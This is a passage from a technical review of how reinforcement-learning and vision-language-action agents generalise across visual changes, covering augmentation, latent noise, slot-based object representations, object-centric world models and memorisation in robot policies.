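Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, addressed this in October 2026 by training the predictions to agree across different versions of an image. VIGOR gives half the images in each batch a small shift and gives the other half a shift and an overlay. From either version, the model has to predict the latent of the next image with only a small shift:

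loss = ‖predicted next latent − latent of the slightly shifted next image‖²

Another loss pulls the latent of a heavily altered image towards that of the same image with only a shift.

Park and colleagues tested VIGOR against eight baselines on six DMControl tasks and four robot-arm tasks from Robosuite. All agents trained on clean images. The tests changed object colours, background colours, background videos, camera position and three properties of the lighting. The table gives average returns over ten training runs.

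| Method | Main idea | DMControl | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | small random shifts | 626.1 | 41.0 |
| SVEA | steadier targets under augmentation | 726.2 | 82.8 |
| SRM | removing random spatial frequencies from images | 752.0 | 91.8 |
| SimGRL | overlays and shifts | 710.2 | 40.3 |
| TD-MPC2 | planning with predicted latents | 599.1 | 40.2 |
| DreamerV3 | a learned model that also reconstructs images | 635.3 | 64.3 |
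| HRSSM | DreamerV3 with a bisimulation-based loss | 663.1 | 45.1 |
| Dr. G | a learned model that matches augmented views | 623.7 | 54.0 |
| VIGOR | predictions that agree across augmented views | 777.6 | 131.8 |

VIGOR improved greatly on TD-MPC2, the method it extends. It beat the best baseline by only 3.4% on DMControl but by 43.6% on Robosuite. However, its Robosuite average combines very different task scores, from 332.6 for putting a peg in a hole to 15.5 for fitting a nut.

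Mixing mild and strong alterations worked better than using either alone. In a smaller comparison on two DMControl tasks, applying overlays to every image gave 48% of VIGOR's score, while using only small shifts gave 83%. On two Robosuite tasks, overlays did better than shifts, with 62% of VIGOR's score against 47%.

Park and colleagues conclude that agreement between predictions, rather than the particular augmentation, makes the agent robust. Their results only partly support this. Versions of VIGOR with other augmentations did well overall, but the version with random convolution did much worse when videos replaced the background. No method kept reliable control when the camera rotated, which changes the apparent shape and arrangement of everything on screen.

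### Noise in the network's internal description

Zelezetsky and colleagues, whose paper appeared in November 2026, alter the latent directly instead of the image. They first examined how changes in appearance affect the latent in their own simple platform game. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the latents varied most during training. The first ten directions accounted for 87.5% of the average displacement caused by new backgrounds and nearly all the change in spread.

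Their method, Latent Space Perturbation, adds random noise along the leading directions during training:

ẑ = z + Σᵢ pᵢσᵢεᵢvᵢ

Here z is the original latent, vᵢ is a direction, σᵢ is the standard deviation of the training latents along that direction, εᵢ is a random number from a standard normal distribution, and pᵢ sets the strength of the noise. If σᵢ is 4 and pᵢ is 0.9, the noise along vᵢ has a standard deviation of 3.6. The policy has to choose good actions despite this noise, so a similar shift in the latent caused by a new background should do less harm.

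The noise improved the return in the platform game by up to 20%, but equal noise in every direction made the agent worse. On the robot-arm door-opening task, SAC reached a reward of about 20 with the method and 13 without it.

The researchers also compared PPO plus the noise with nine baselines, including plain PPO, SVEA and SGQN, on five Procgen games. It scored higher than plain PPO in all five and had a smaller gap between training and test scores. It led clearly in Bigfish, while a method called CTRL was best in Heist. The best noise strength varied from 0.8 to 1.1 between games, so some of its advantage may come from tuning.

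Adding strong noise in these directions could also hide real differences between situations. In the analysis of the platform game, the training images varied in the agent's position and the layout but not in appearance, so the leading directions must carry information that the agent needs. A new background moves the latent along the same directions. This fits the finding that performance fell when the noise was too strong. The method's advantage also shrank when the experimenters inverted all the colours, because this moved the latents in directions in which they had varied little during training.

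### Repainting a familiar house

Most of these benchmarks change several things at once or report only an average. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (Srivastava, Sathish and Rao, November 2026) tested such changes separately in simulated houses. An agent learned to find one object, such as a bed, in one house. The experimenters then changed the house's appearance but kept the floor plan, object positions, goal and the starting points used for testing.

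Eight kinds of agent succeeded, on average, 94% of the time in the original house. The average stayed at 94% with added clutter and was 92% under new lighting, but fell to 66% with new walls, floors and ceilings. For a PPO agent trained from scratch, replacing only the goal object with another of the same type lowered success from 94% to 58%, although this hardly changed the overall colours of the image. The agent had apparently learned to recognise one particular bed, and hiding the background would not have corrected this.

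Randomly changing brightness, contrast, saturation and hue during training did not reliably help. With new surfaces, lighting, sky and objects, PPO succeeded 29% of the time without these changes in training and 35% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Using DINOv2, an image network pretrained on other pictures and not trained further, raised PPO's success to 65%. TD-MPC2 reached 82% with the same network, compared with 54% with an image network trained from scratch. These agents also differed in other ways, such as image resolution, so pretraining may not explain the whole improvement.

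### Memorisation that a new appearance cannot expose

A high score in a repainted house is good evidence that the agent doesn't depend on the original paint, but not that it can find a bed in another house. Srivastava and colleagues tested agents from starting points not used in training, so a single memorised series of actions is unlikely to explain the scores. But an agent could still have learned the way to the bed from each part of that one floor plan. Testing with new wallpaper in the key game has the same limit, since it shows only whether the agent learned the wallpaper policy.

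In the DMControl benchmark, the training background is always the same, so an agent can't use it to tell levels apart, as it could with striped or dotted wallpaper. Better scores on this benchmark therefore show that the network recognises the robot more reliably, but not that the same method would stop an agent from memorising a small set of game levels.

Procgen comes closer to answering that question because its held-out levels have new layouts as well as new pictures. But this also makes the gain from latent noise harder to explain, since the noise may have helped with the layouts or the pictures. Testing the same agents on old layouts with new pictures, and on new layouts with old pictures, could separate the two effects.

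Neither test would detect the Pong shortcut. Recolouring or shifting a frame affects the ball and both paddles together, so the opponent's paddle still follows the ball in every augmented image. An agent could become very robust to new colours and still lose if the opponent stood still.

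## Experiments with objects discovered by the network

Someone has to specify the objects for object masks and object lists, usually by writing rules for each game or reading its memory. A network can also learn to divide images into objects without labels. It stores a description of each object in a slot, a vector of numbers, and the agent's policy receives the slots instead of the image. This removes the need to write a detector, but nobody controls what the slots contain, so they may describe the background and leave out an important object such as a ball.

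### How Slot Attention divides a picture

Many recent methods build on Slot Attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, each describing a small patch and its location. A second set of vectors, called slots, starts out random, and the method refines them, usually over three rounds.

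In each round, it scores how well every patch i matches every slot j, then converts the scores into shares:

Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D

aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ)

Here k and q are learned linear functions whose outputs have length D. The second formula is a softmax over the slots, which makes the shares of each patch add up to 1. If one slot receives more of a patch, the others therefore receive less.

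The method then averages the patches, weighted by each slot's shares, and a small recurrent network called a GRU combines this average with the slot's previous value:

uⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ v(xᵢ) / Σᵢ aᵢⱼ

new sⱼ = GRU(sⱼ, uⱼ)

where v is another learned linear function.

Suppose a picture has only two patches. One shows the player and has features (2, 0), and the other shows the key and has features (0, 2). Slot A happens to start at (1.2, 0.8) and slot B at (0.8, 1.2). To keep the arithmetic short, leave out the learned functions, the division by √D and the GRU, so that each slot simply becomes its weighted average. The player patch scores 2.4 with A and 1.6 with B, so A's share of it is

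e^2.4 / (e^2.4 + e^1.6) ≈ 0.69

By symmetry, A's share of the key patch is 0.31. A's new value is 0.69 × (2, 0) + 0.31 × (0, 2) = (1.38, 0.62), which is closer to the player's features. A's share of the player patch then rises to 0.82 in the second round and 0.93 in the third, while B moves towards the key. If the slots had started with identical values, they would have split both patches evenly in every round and stayed identical.

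The learned functions get their training signal from reconstruction. A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture x̂ⱼ and a mask mⱼ, with the masks adding up to 1 at every pixel. Training minimises

loss = ‖image − Σⱼ mⱼ ⊙ x̂ⱼ‖²

A slot can hold only a limited amount of information, and the pixels of one object are usually easier to describe together than a mix of pixels from several objects. Dividing the picture by object is therefore an efficient way to reduce the error.

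This worked very well on simple images. On computer-generated scenes of up to six solid shapes, the masks scored 98.8 on a scale where 0 is a random division and 100 matches the true outlines. The same model could also divide scenes of up to ten objects when given more slots. On another set of images, one of five training runs cut the pictures into stripes. Locatello and colleagues expected the method to struggle with complicated backgrounds and textures.

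Slots don't remove the background, because each patch's shares across the slots add up to 1. The wallpaper in the key game would therefore have to go into at least one slot, and a policy could still use it to recognise the level. Locatello and colleagues found that a plain background typically spread across all the slots.

*More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026), a study of robots that learn by imitation, argues that slots nevertheless make some shortcuts harder, because no slot can cover the whole image and so none contains statistics of the entire scene. But a policy that reads all the slots can recombine them. In one of the paper's examples, the largest slot covers 122 of the image's 196 patches and represents the table, while smaller ones represent the cube and its goal.

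### Where pretrained slots helped agents

In *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared slots with other inputs to find out when slots help an agent. They trained several slot models on images, then trained PPO agents on the resulting slots for 2 million steps. Other agents used an ordinary convolutional network, a pretrained description of the whole image, a grid of patches, or the true state of the game.

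Four of the tasks took place in a simple two-dimensional world where the agent was a red circle. The table gives success rates for SLATE, a method related to Slot Attention that reconstructs images with a transformer. The policy processed the slots with either another transformer, which can compare them with each other, or a simple network.

| Task | SLATE, transformer | SLATE, simple network | Inputs without objects |
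|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a blue square and avoid other objects | 98.5% | 90% | mostly above 80% |
| Push the blue square to a goal area | 78.7% | 3% | about 80% with a convolutional network |
| Reach the only object without a duplicate | 97.9% | 23.8% | below about 50% |
| Reach the only object with a different colour or shape | 98.0% | 22.9% | below about 50% |

Slots made a large difference when the agent had to compare objects. The agent did not need them to find a fixed target, and the ordinary convolutional network learned the pushing task faster. Slot Attention failed at pushing, even in a larger version. A grid of patches did not solve the comparison tasks even with a transformer, so dividing the image into parts was not enough. The simple network's results show that good slots were not enough either.

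Yoon and colleagues then changed the number of objects without retraining the agents. Agents with slots generally still did well, including on the comparison tasks, where extra objects create new combinations. But in the target and pushing tasks, agents with other inputs did about as well. The slot models had already been trained on pictures with varying numbers of objects, so perhaps only the policy had not been trained on the new numbers.

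New colours were harder for the agents. Changing the colours of irrelevant objects had little effect, but in the comparison tasks every successful agent got much worse. Agents given the true state fell from almost 100% to 30% or less, because their input represented each type of object by a code number and they had never seen the new codes. Agents given slots mostly did better, presumably because the learned description of a new colour can be similar to that of a familiar one.

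These tests measure generalisation to new sets of objects, but they provide little evidence about whether agents memorise levels. The objects start in random places in every episode, so an agent can't succeed by remembering a few layouts. Training the same agents on ten fixed layouts and testing them on new ones would show whether slots discourage memorisation.

### More cubes than in training

In *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024) tested larger changes in the number of objects. A simulated robot arm had to push coloured cubes to the positions shown in a goal image. Their image model describes a scene with particles instead of slots, each with an explicit position, size, depth and description of the nearby pixels. A transformer compares the particles in the current images with those in the goal images.

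With more than one cube, an agent given a single description of each whole image could not learn the task. The particle agent trained on three cubes and could then handle up to six, although its average return fell roughly linearly as cubes were added. The image model that supplies the particles had already trained on scenes with six cubes, so only the policy was generalising from three to six. In a sorting task, the particle agent gathered twelve cubes of three colours around the matching goals.

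Haramati and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the gradual decline. They assume that the correct value of an action is an average over the objects, with each object's contribution depending on the others through attention weights. Suppose training on up to M objects leaves an error of at most ε in the value estimate and δ in the attention weights. With k more objects, the error is then at most

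3ε + (3(M + k) + 2)δ / (1 − γ)

For an agent trained on three objects and tested on five, the second term is 17δ/(1 − γ). Rewards in the theorem lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ). An attention error of 0.01 could therefore shift the estimate by up to 17% of that maximum. The theorem requires k to be smaller than M, so it does not cover the tests with six and twelve cubes.

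It also applies only when the task requires much the same procedure for each object. Pushing cubes to separate goals meets this condition fairly well, but the key game does not, because adding a second lamp would not have the agent repeat a procedure it already knows.

### World models built from objects

A world model is a network that predicts what will happen after each action. An agent can practise on these predictions or use them to plan ahead, so it needs less real play. An object-based world model predicts how each object will change and affect the others.

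Zhang and colleagues built OC-STORM with a pretrained segmentation network instead of learning slots. A person marks the important objects in about 6 to 12 frames, and the network follows them and produces a vector for each. The world model receives these vectors, which worked better than masks, and a small version of the image. The table compares OC-STORM with STORM, the same kind of world model without objects, after 100,000 frames of each Atari game. A score of 100% equals that of the human reference player.

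| Games | STORM | OC-STORM |
|---|---|---|
| All 26 games, average | 114.2% | 134.8% |
| All 26 games, median | 42.5% | 43.8% |
| 13 games where the network can find every important object | 147.7% | 186.2% |
| The other 13 games | 80.8% | 83.4% |

The median hardly changed, so the gain comes mainly from large improvements in some games. In Hollow Knight, a modern game with elaborate scenery, OC-STORM beat the boss Mage Lord in 48% of fights, while STORM did so in 5%. Against another boss, God Tamer, OC-STORM won less often than STORM (55% versus 70%), although its average return was higher. The object vectors are poorly suited to representing walls and open spaces, so OC-STORM still needs the image.

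STICA, which Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026) describe in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, learns its slots without annotations while the agent trains. It keeps a separate, unchanging vector for the static background. Its policy scores each slot from 0 to 1 and multiplies the attention to that slot by the score. If the key and the lamp start with equal attention but score 0.9 and 0.1, the key ends up with nine times the lamp's weight. The paper calls these causality scores, but they measure only how much the policy depends on each slot.

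| Test | STICA | DreamerV3 | TWM | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym, average return on eight tasks | 12.38 | 10.20 | 8.39 | 3.73 |
| Reach a target object | 73.7% | 67.7% | 72.7% | not tested |
| Push an object to a goal | 33.3% | 15.6% | 8.0% | not tested |
| Touch an object with a robot finger | 86.7% | 69.7% | 77.2% | 59.0% |

The three baselines don't divide the scene into objects. In Safety Gym, the agent moves through a three-dimensional space in first-person view and has to reach targets or press buttons. STICA learned fastest on seven of the eight tasks, but DreamerV3 did clearly better on one of the simplest, scoring 19.13 against STICA's 13.63.

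Nishimoto and Matsubara also tested STICA with parts removed on two of the button tasks. An object-based world model with an ordinary policy was only marginally better than TWM. Most of the improvement came from letting the policy and value networks work with separate objects, and especially from the attention scores. The separate background vector helped modestly. It would help less in the key game, because one unchanging vector can't describe three different wallpapers and the slots would have to represent the rest.

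In *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026) use slots for planning. Their system, ObjectZero, tries out possible sequences of actions in its world model and spends more computation on the promising ones. It predicts each slot's next value from the slot itself, the action a and its interactions with every other slot:

next sᵢ = node(sᵢ, a, Σⱼ≠ᵢ edge(sᵢ, sⱼ, a))

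The functions "node" and "edge" are networks shared by all the slots, so what they learn about one object can apply to another. Computation grows quickly with the number of slots, because 6 slots have 30 ordered pairs and 12 slots have 132.

The experiments covered two robot tasks, touching a target object and lifting a block. ObjectZero learned faster than most of the other methods, but only about as fast as EfficientZeroV2, the slot-free planning system it extends. This is the closest comparison in the study, and it gives little evidence that the slots themselves helped. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor called COMET, which adds attention scores like STICA's. Across eight tasks, COMET had a higher average score than its baselines early in training.

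All these scores come from the games or tasks the agents trained on. They show that using objects can reduce how much an agent needs to play, but they don't measure a generalisation gap. An agent that learns faster may also memorise a small set of levels faster. Testing world models on held-out Procgen levels would show whether what they learn generalises.

### Why reconstruction overlooks small objects

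Reconstruction error weights every pixel equally. Suppose an image has 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and a ball covers four of them and is 0.5 brighter than the background. Leaving out the ball adds 4 × 0.5² = 1 to the total squared error. An error of only 0.02 in each of the other 7,052 pixels adds about 2.8. Halving that barely visible error removes about 2.1, twice as much as drawing the ball does. A network with limited capacity can therefore reduce its loss more by refining the background, even though the agent needs to see the ball to play.

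Zhang and colleagues found that in Hollow Knight, STORM reproduced the scenery accurately but left out the player and the boss. Slots don't prevent this kind of failure. In *Unsupervised Structural Scene Decomposition via Foreground-Aware Slot Attention with Pseudo-Mask Guidance* (2025), the model sometimes absorbed very small objects into the background. It also merged neighbouring objects in crowded scenes, especially when they looked alike.

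A model can also split one object across several slots. *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (2026) links part of this problem to the squared error, which blurs the boundaries between objects. Its method subdivides slots in stages and adds a loss that preserves the structure of the image. On a set of internet videos, the method raised agreement with the true object outlines from 36.1 to 44.8 out of 100, so many of the divisions were still wrong.

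Agents can still learn well when the network divides a scene into objects imperfectly. In a robot task, Yoon and colleagues found that SLATE sometimes split objects between slots and did not capture the robot's finger accurately, but the agents still learned faster and succeeded more often than those with a convolutional network. The slots together probably held enough information for the policy to recover the positions, though a policy can't recover the position of a ball that no slot describes.

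### Motion cues and pretrained features

The pixels of a moving object usually move together, so video can reveal objects that a single image does not. Delfosse, Stammer and colleagues (2022) used this in *Boosting Object Representation Learning via Motion and Object Continuity*. Their method estimates which pixels move between frames and trains the network to locate objects there. Another loss trains the network to give the same object similar descriptions from one frame to the next, and to give different objects dissimilar descriptions.

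The method was tested on eight Atari games with Slot Attention and with SPACE, which looks for objects in each cell of a grid. Trained on reconstruction alone, SPACE had an average detection score of 38% and failed even in Pong. Adding motion and continuity to the training raised the score to 85%. Slot Attention improved from 4% to 95% on a different measure, which compares how pixels are grouped.

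To test whether the better detections were good enough for play, Delfosse and colleagues trained policies on exact positions from the game's memory. They then replaced those positions with the output of SPACE, without retraining the policies. A small classifier, trained on 16 labelled examples of each object type, identified the objects.

| Source of positions | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Game memory | 20 | 36 |
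| SPACE | −21 | −3.5 |
| SPACE with motion and continuity | −11 | 8.4 |

The motion cues helped considerably, but agents using the improved detector still lost most Pong games. Results varied widely between runs, and the best agent averaged 4.8. A policy trained on the detector's output might have learned to tolerate some of its errors, as agents did with artificially noisy object lists. The experiment measures how well detection supports an existing policy and does not test whether an agent generalises.

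Using motion to discover objects also biases the network towards objects that move. In the key game, only the player moves, so a network relying on motion would detect the player and miss the key. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge this bias and reduce it by changing the relative weights of the losses during training.

Another remedy is to change what the slots reconstruct. DINOSAUR, one of the models that ObjectZero uses, reconstructs the features of a pretrained image network instead of pixels. These features describe what a patch contains, so small errors in brightness should matter less. *FORLA* (2025) notes that label-free training on pixels can struggle with complex real images and that recent work on such images relies on pretrained features. *QASA* (2026) describes the same change as a way to make slots work on real images.

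Pretrained features don't indicate which objects matter for a task, and an object much smaller than a patch may barely affect them. Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov still consider the difficulty of dividing realistic scenes into objects a major barrier to using ObjectZero outside simple environments.

*Shepherding Slots to Objects* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2023) adds one module to Slot Attention that reduces distraction from background noise and another that indicates where the slots should attend. These modules made the division of single images more consistent on four datasets. They address the reliability of the slots, but not their relevance to an agent's task.

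### Using the task to choose what to describe

A network could instead describe only what the agent needs. *TaskSense* (2026) points out that reconstructing the whole image works against this aim, because it forces the internal description to include details that an attention mask has just removed. Its world model therefore reconstructs only the masked image:

loss = −log p(masked image | internal state, mask)

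The decoder also receives the mask, so the internal state does not have to encode which parts of the image are blank. Reconstruction alone could not select a useful mask, because a completely blank image would be the easiest to reproduce. The method therefore also needs a signal from the task.

Reward can supply that signal, but the model must also represent the image in enough detail. *StarWM* (2026) uses an eight-by-eight attention grid. With a simulated robot at half its original height and width, the agent still learned well in clean scenes but did worse in a visually harder setting. The paper predicts that using reward to guide attention would help with small objects, but leaves testing this to future work.

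Even a perfect detector guided by reward could preserve a shortcut. In Pong, a method that selects objects by reward is likely to keep the opponent's paddle as well as the ball, because both help to predict the next point. STICA's attention scores could likewise favour the lamp over the key.

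## Tests of large pretrained agents for memorised scenes and actions

Most of the agents described so far had to learn what objects look like from the games or tasks they trained on. A vision-language model has already learned this from large collections of pictures and text, so it can usually find a named object, such as a bottle, in an unfamiliar image. Further training turns it into a vision-language-action model (VLA), which receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm.

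Vision-language-action models (VLAs) usually learn actions by imitating recorded demonstrations, also called supervised fine-tuning, rather than by reinforcement learning. Most tests of memorisation in VLAs examine models trained this way, so they don't directly show the effects of training on reward.

### Moving the objects in a familiar benchmark

In the LIBERO benchmark, a simulated arm carries out tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. The test tasks repeat the training tasks, with changes in starting position too small to notice. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes in *LIBERO-PRO*, moving objects, altering their colours and sizes, rewording instructions, setting new tasks and replacing the surroundings.

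OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, three VLAs trained by imitation, succeeded more than 90% of the time on the original tasks. When objects were moved or the task changed, their success rates often fell to almost zero. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, while π0.5 sometimes succeeded at distances up to about 0.4 units.

Zhou and colleagues also removed a bottle of salad dressing that the arm was instructed to pick up. The arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and grasped the air. When a can of soup was there instead, it grasped the can. Replacing the instruction with random letters hardly changed the arm's movements.

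Failures with moved objects are stronger evidence of memorisation than grasping at air. A policy has to output some movement, and no demonstration shows what to do when the bottle is missing. When the bottle has only moved, the arm could still complete the task.

The exact scores are not settled. *LIBERO-PRO* reports no success for π0 on one group of tasks with moved objects, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 14% in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) uses a corrected version of the evaluation. Averages can also hide complete failure on some tests. OpenVLA has an overall LIBERO-PRO score of 0.52 but solves none of the tests with moved objects or changed tasks, as *RageVLA* (2026) points out. Its memorised movements still work when only an object's colour or the wording of the instruction changes.

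In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates for three of the models. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 learned by imitation, while RIPT-VLA's training included reinforcement learning.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | RIPT-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 97.5% |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 78.5% | 90.4% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 87.9% |
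| Reworded instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 80.1% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% | 58.3% |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 36.7% |

New backgrounds barely reduced the performance of OpenVLA-OFT and RIPT-VLA, so hiding the background would have helped them little. The layout figures combine two changes with different effects. Several models, including π0 and RIPT-VLA, had learned to ignore distractions, so their performance fell only slightly when Fei and colleagues added unfamiliar objects. It fell much more when the researchers moved the target, because the models had not learned to look for it.

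Fei and colleagues raised OpenVLA-OFT's overall score from 67.9% to 79.5% by training a version of it on over 20,000 varied demonstrations from altered scenes. Success with new camera positions rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. By October 2026, *ΔWAM* (2026) had reported 87.8% overall, 2.1 points above π0.5, but it still describes large rearrangements of the scene as unsolved.

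### Whether the scene or the instruction misleads the arm

A robot arm that goes to the wrong place may be repeating the movement it learned for that scene, or going to a place it learned to associate with a word in the instruction. Suppose that in one training scene the arm always picks up soup on the left, while butter stands unused on the right. In another scene it always picks up butter in the middle. If the experimenter asks for butter in the soup scene, an arm that follows the scene goes left, an arm that associates "butter" with a place goes to the middle, and only an arm that looks for the butter goes right.

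Zhang and colleagues ran tests of this kind on six VLAs. OpenVLA-OFT and two others acted according to the scene. π0 and its variant π0-FAST responded to the instruction by going to the object's old place, and π0.5 did the same in most episodes.

The structure of the training tasks helps explain why a model can follow the scene instead of the instruction. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1% of the LIBERO tasks. But in the group where ten tasks share one scene, it completed only 10%, about what it would get by always doing the same task. In the other groups, the image usually identifies the task, so training doesn't require the model to use the instruction.

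Fang and colleagues then gave three models new instructions in familiar scenes and removed the object that the arm had learned to pick up there. Average success rose from 20% to 40%. As with the opponent's paddle in Pong, removing the misleading object helped, but this required knowing which object was misleading.

### A model that finds the object but reaches elsewhere

A pretrained model might fail because robot training has damaged its ability to find objects, or because it finds them but bases its actions on something else. Hüyük and colleagues' distinction between recognition and decision applies here too.

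Zhang and colleagues examined attention, the weights that determine how much each part of a network's input draws on the other parts. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from the word for the bottle to its new position rose from 0% to 30% in π0.5, but attention in π0 did not shift with the bottle. With both models, the robot arm still mostly went to where objects had been before they were moved.

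Attention alone doesn't prove that π0.5 used the information, so Zhang and colleagues blocked parts of the network. The instruction can affect the arm's movement directly, or through the image by marking where the named object is. With nothing blocked, the arm reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. When the objects were in their usual places, the arm still reached them in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. The direct route was therefore almost unnecessary when the objects were in their usual places, but it sent the arm to the wrong place once the object had moved.

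Their correction changes the arm's movement without retraining the network:

corrected movement = v + a·v_g − b·v_d

Here v is the network's predicted adjustment to the movement it is generating, v_g is the part that comes through the image, and v_d is the part that comes directly from the instruction. Zhang and colleagues set a to 5 and b to 1.

Suppose positive values move the arm towards the object and negative values move it towards the object's old place. If v_g is 1, v_d is −3 and the effects add, v is −2 and the arm goes to the old place. The corrected value is −2 + 5 + 3 = 6, so the arm goes to the object. Fang and colleagues' earlier method strengthens the effect of the whole instruction, by a factor of 1.5 for π0.5. In this example, that would give −3 and make the error worse.

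The correction raised success from 16.6% to 40.8% on the tasks where π0.5 had the most trouble with moved objects. On the original tasks, success fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. The experimenters chose a and b using some of the starting positions they later tested, so the gain may be a little overstated. The correction failed for a bottle of barbecue sauce, which the network did not reliably distinguish from other objects.

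Even π0-FAST reached 80% of targets that had moved less than 20 centimetres, so these arms were not simply replaying a fixed series of movements. However, it reached only 3% of targets that had moved more than 30 centimetres. When an arm went to the wrong place, the destination probably came from memory, while the camera still guided small adjustments near the end.

### Imitation and reinforcement on the same model

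Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared imitation with reinforcement learning. They first trained one vision-language model briefly by imitation, then continued with either more imitation or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

In the card game, the model has to combine four card values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model follows instructions through city streets. It trains with compass directions such as "north" and must use "left" and "right" in the test. Separate tests change only the appearance, from black cards to red ones or from New York to other cities. The table gives accuracy on the altered versions.

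| Altered task | Before further training | After reinforcement | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images, new directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

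Reinforcement improved every score, while imitation lowered them all. The methods differed in more than the reward, because the model trained by reinforcement could also revise its answers after feedback from a checking program. In the text card game, training with up to ten checks improved accuracy on the new values by 5.99 points, while training with one check improved it by only 0.48. Reinforcement failed when Chu and colleagues left out the initial imitation training, and it could not repair a model that had trained by imitation for too long.

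Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, also compared imitation with reinforcement learning (PPO), using OpenVLA to control a simulated arm that puts objects into containers. Imitation stopped improving at about 16,000 demonstrations. PPO did 42.6% better than the best imitation policy on unseen objects and tables. Its advantage was largest when positions changed, including when an object moved partway through an episode, and smaller for new objects and instructions. With new textures, tables and image noise, the two methods did about equally well.

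PPO probably did better than imitation in new conditions because trial and error took the arm through many more positions than the demonstrations did, so it could practise recovering from mistakes. The demonstrations all came from a motion-planning program, and human ones might have been more varied. PPO's lead is also partly due to its higher success in familiar conditions. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduced the experiment and reported average success rates of about 0.94 for PPO and 0.78 for imitation in familiar conditions, and 0.75 and 0.55 in new ones. PPO therefore kept about 80% of its success in new conditions, and imitation kept about 71%.

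Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically make a VLA robust. RIPT-VLA lost about as much performance as OpenVLA-OFT in the *LIBERO-Plus* tests. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) added reinforcement learning in one simulator after imitation, and success on benchmarks outside that training rose by less than one point or barely changed. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) trained a planner that directs a fixed robot policy. Reinforcement learning improved its *LIBERO-Plus* scores by 7.0 points under new lighting but by only 2.2 points with new object layouts. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) added training objectives to PPO and outperformed PPO alone on unseen textures, lighting, target positions and clutter.

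### Varied instructions as a rival explanation

Imitation may have done badly in these comparisons because the demonstrations varied too little. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* with Chu and colleagues' card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They gave their language models the Sokoban board as a grid of text symbols and trained them with the action names "up", "down", "left" and "right". In the test, the instructions assigned a number to each direction instead.

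After ordinary imitation training, the models never solved the puzzle when its actions had new names. To find out why, Lin and colleagues built a fake version in which the instructions specified numbers for the actions but only the old words worked. One model, Qwen, solved 93% of these puzzles. It could still play Sokoban, but it ignored the part of the instructions that had never changed in training.

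They then replaced the action names with random words in each training example, so the model had to read the instructions to know what to output. The table gives Qwen's success rates.

| Training | Original names | Numbers as names | Larger board with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, fixed names | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| Imitation, varied names | 91% | 89% | 9% |
| Imitation, varied names and written reasoning | 100% | 98% | 40% |
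| Reinforcement after brief imitation | 90% | 69% | 10% |

Varied names were enough to correct the reliance on the old words, but they did not help with harder puzzles. The examples of written reasoning did help with those, but they came from another model that had been trained on the task with reinforcement learning, so the best imitation result still depends indirectly on reinforcement learning.

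*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) raises a different objection to Chu and colleagues' result. It found that performance on altered tasks declines when imitation continues too long, and that reinforcement mostly restores lost performance. The final model is barely better than the best one from earlier in the imitation stage. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave both methods the same number of attempts at each problem and found that imitation generalised as well as reinforcement, and better when the training data was carefully mixed.

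These challenges suggest that the variety of the training data explains much of what researchers had attributed to the learning method. They come from tests of language models on puzzles and reasoning problems, so they don't overturn the robot results.

### Text and object positions instead of images

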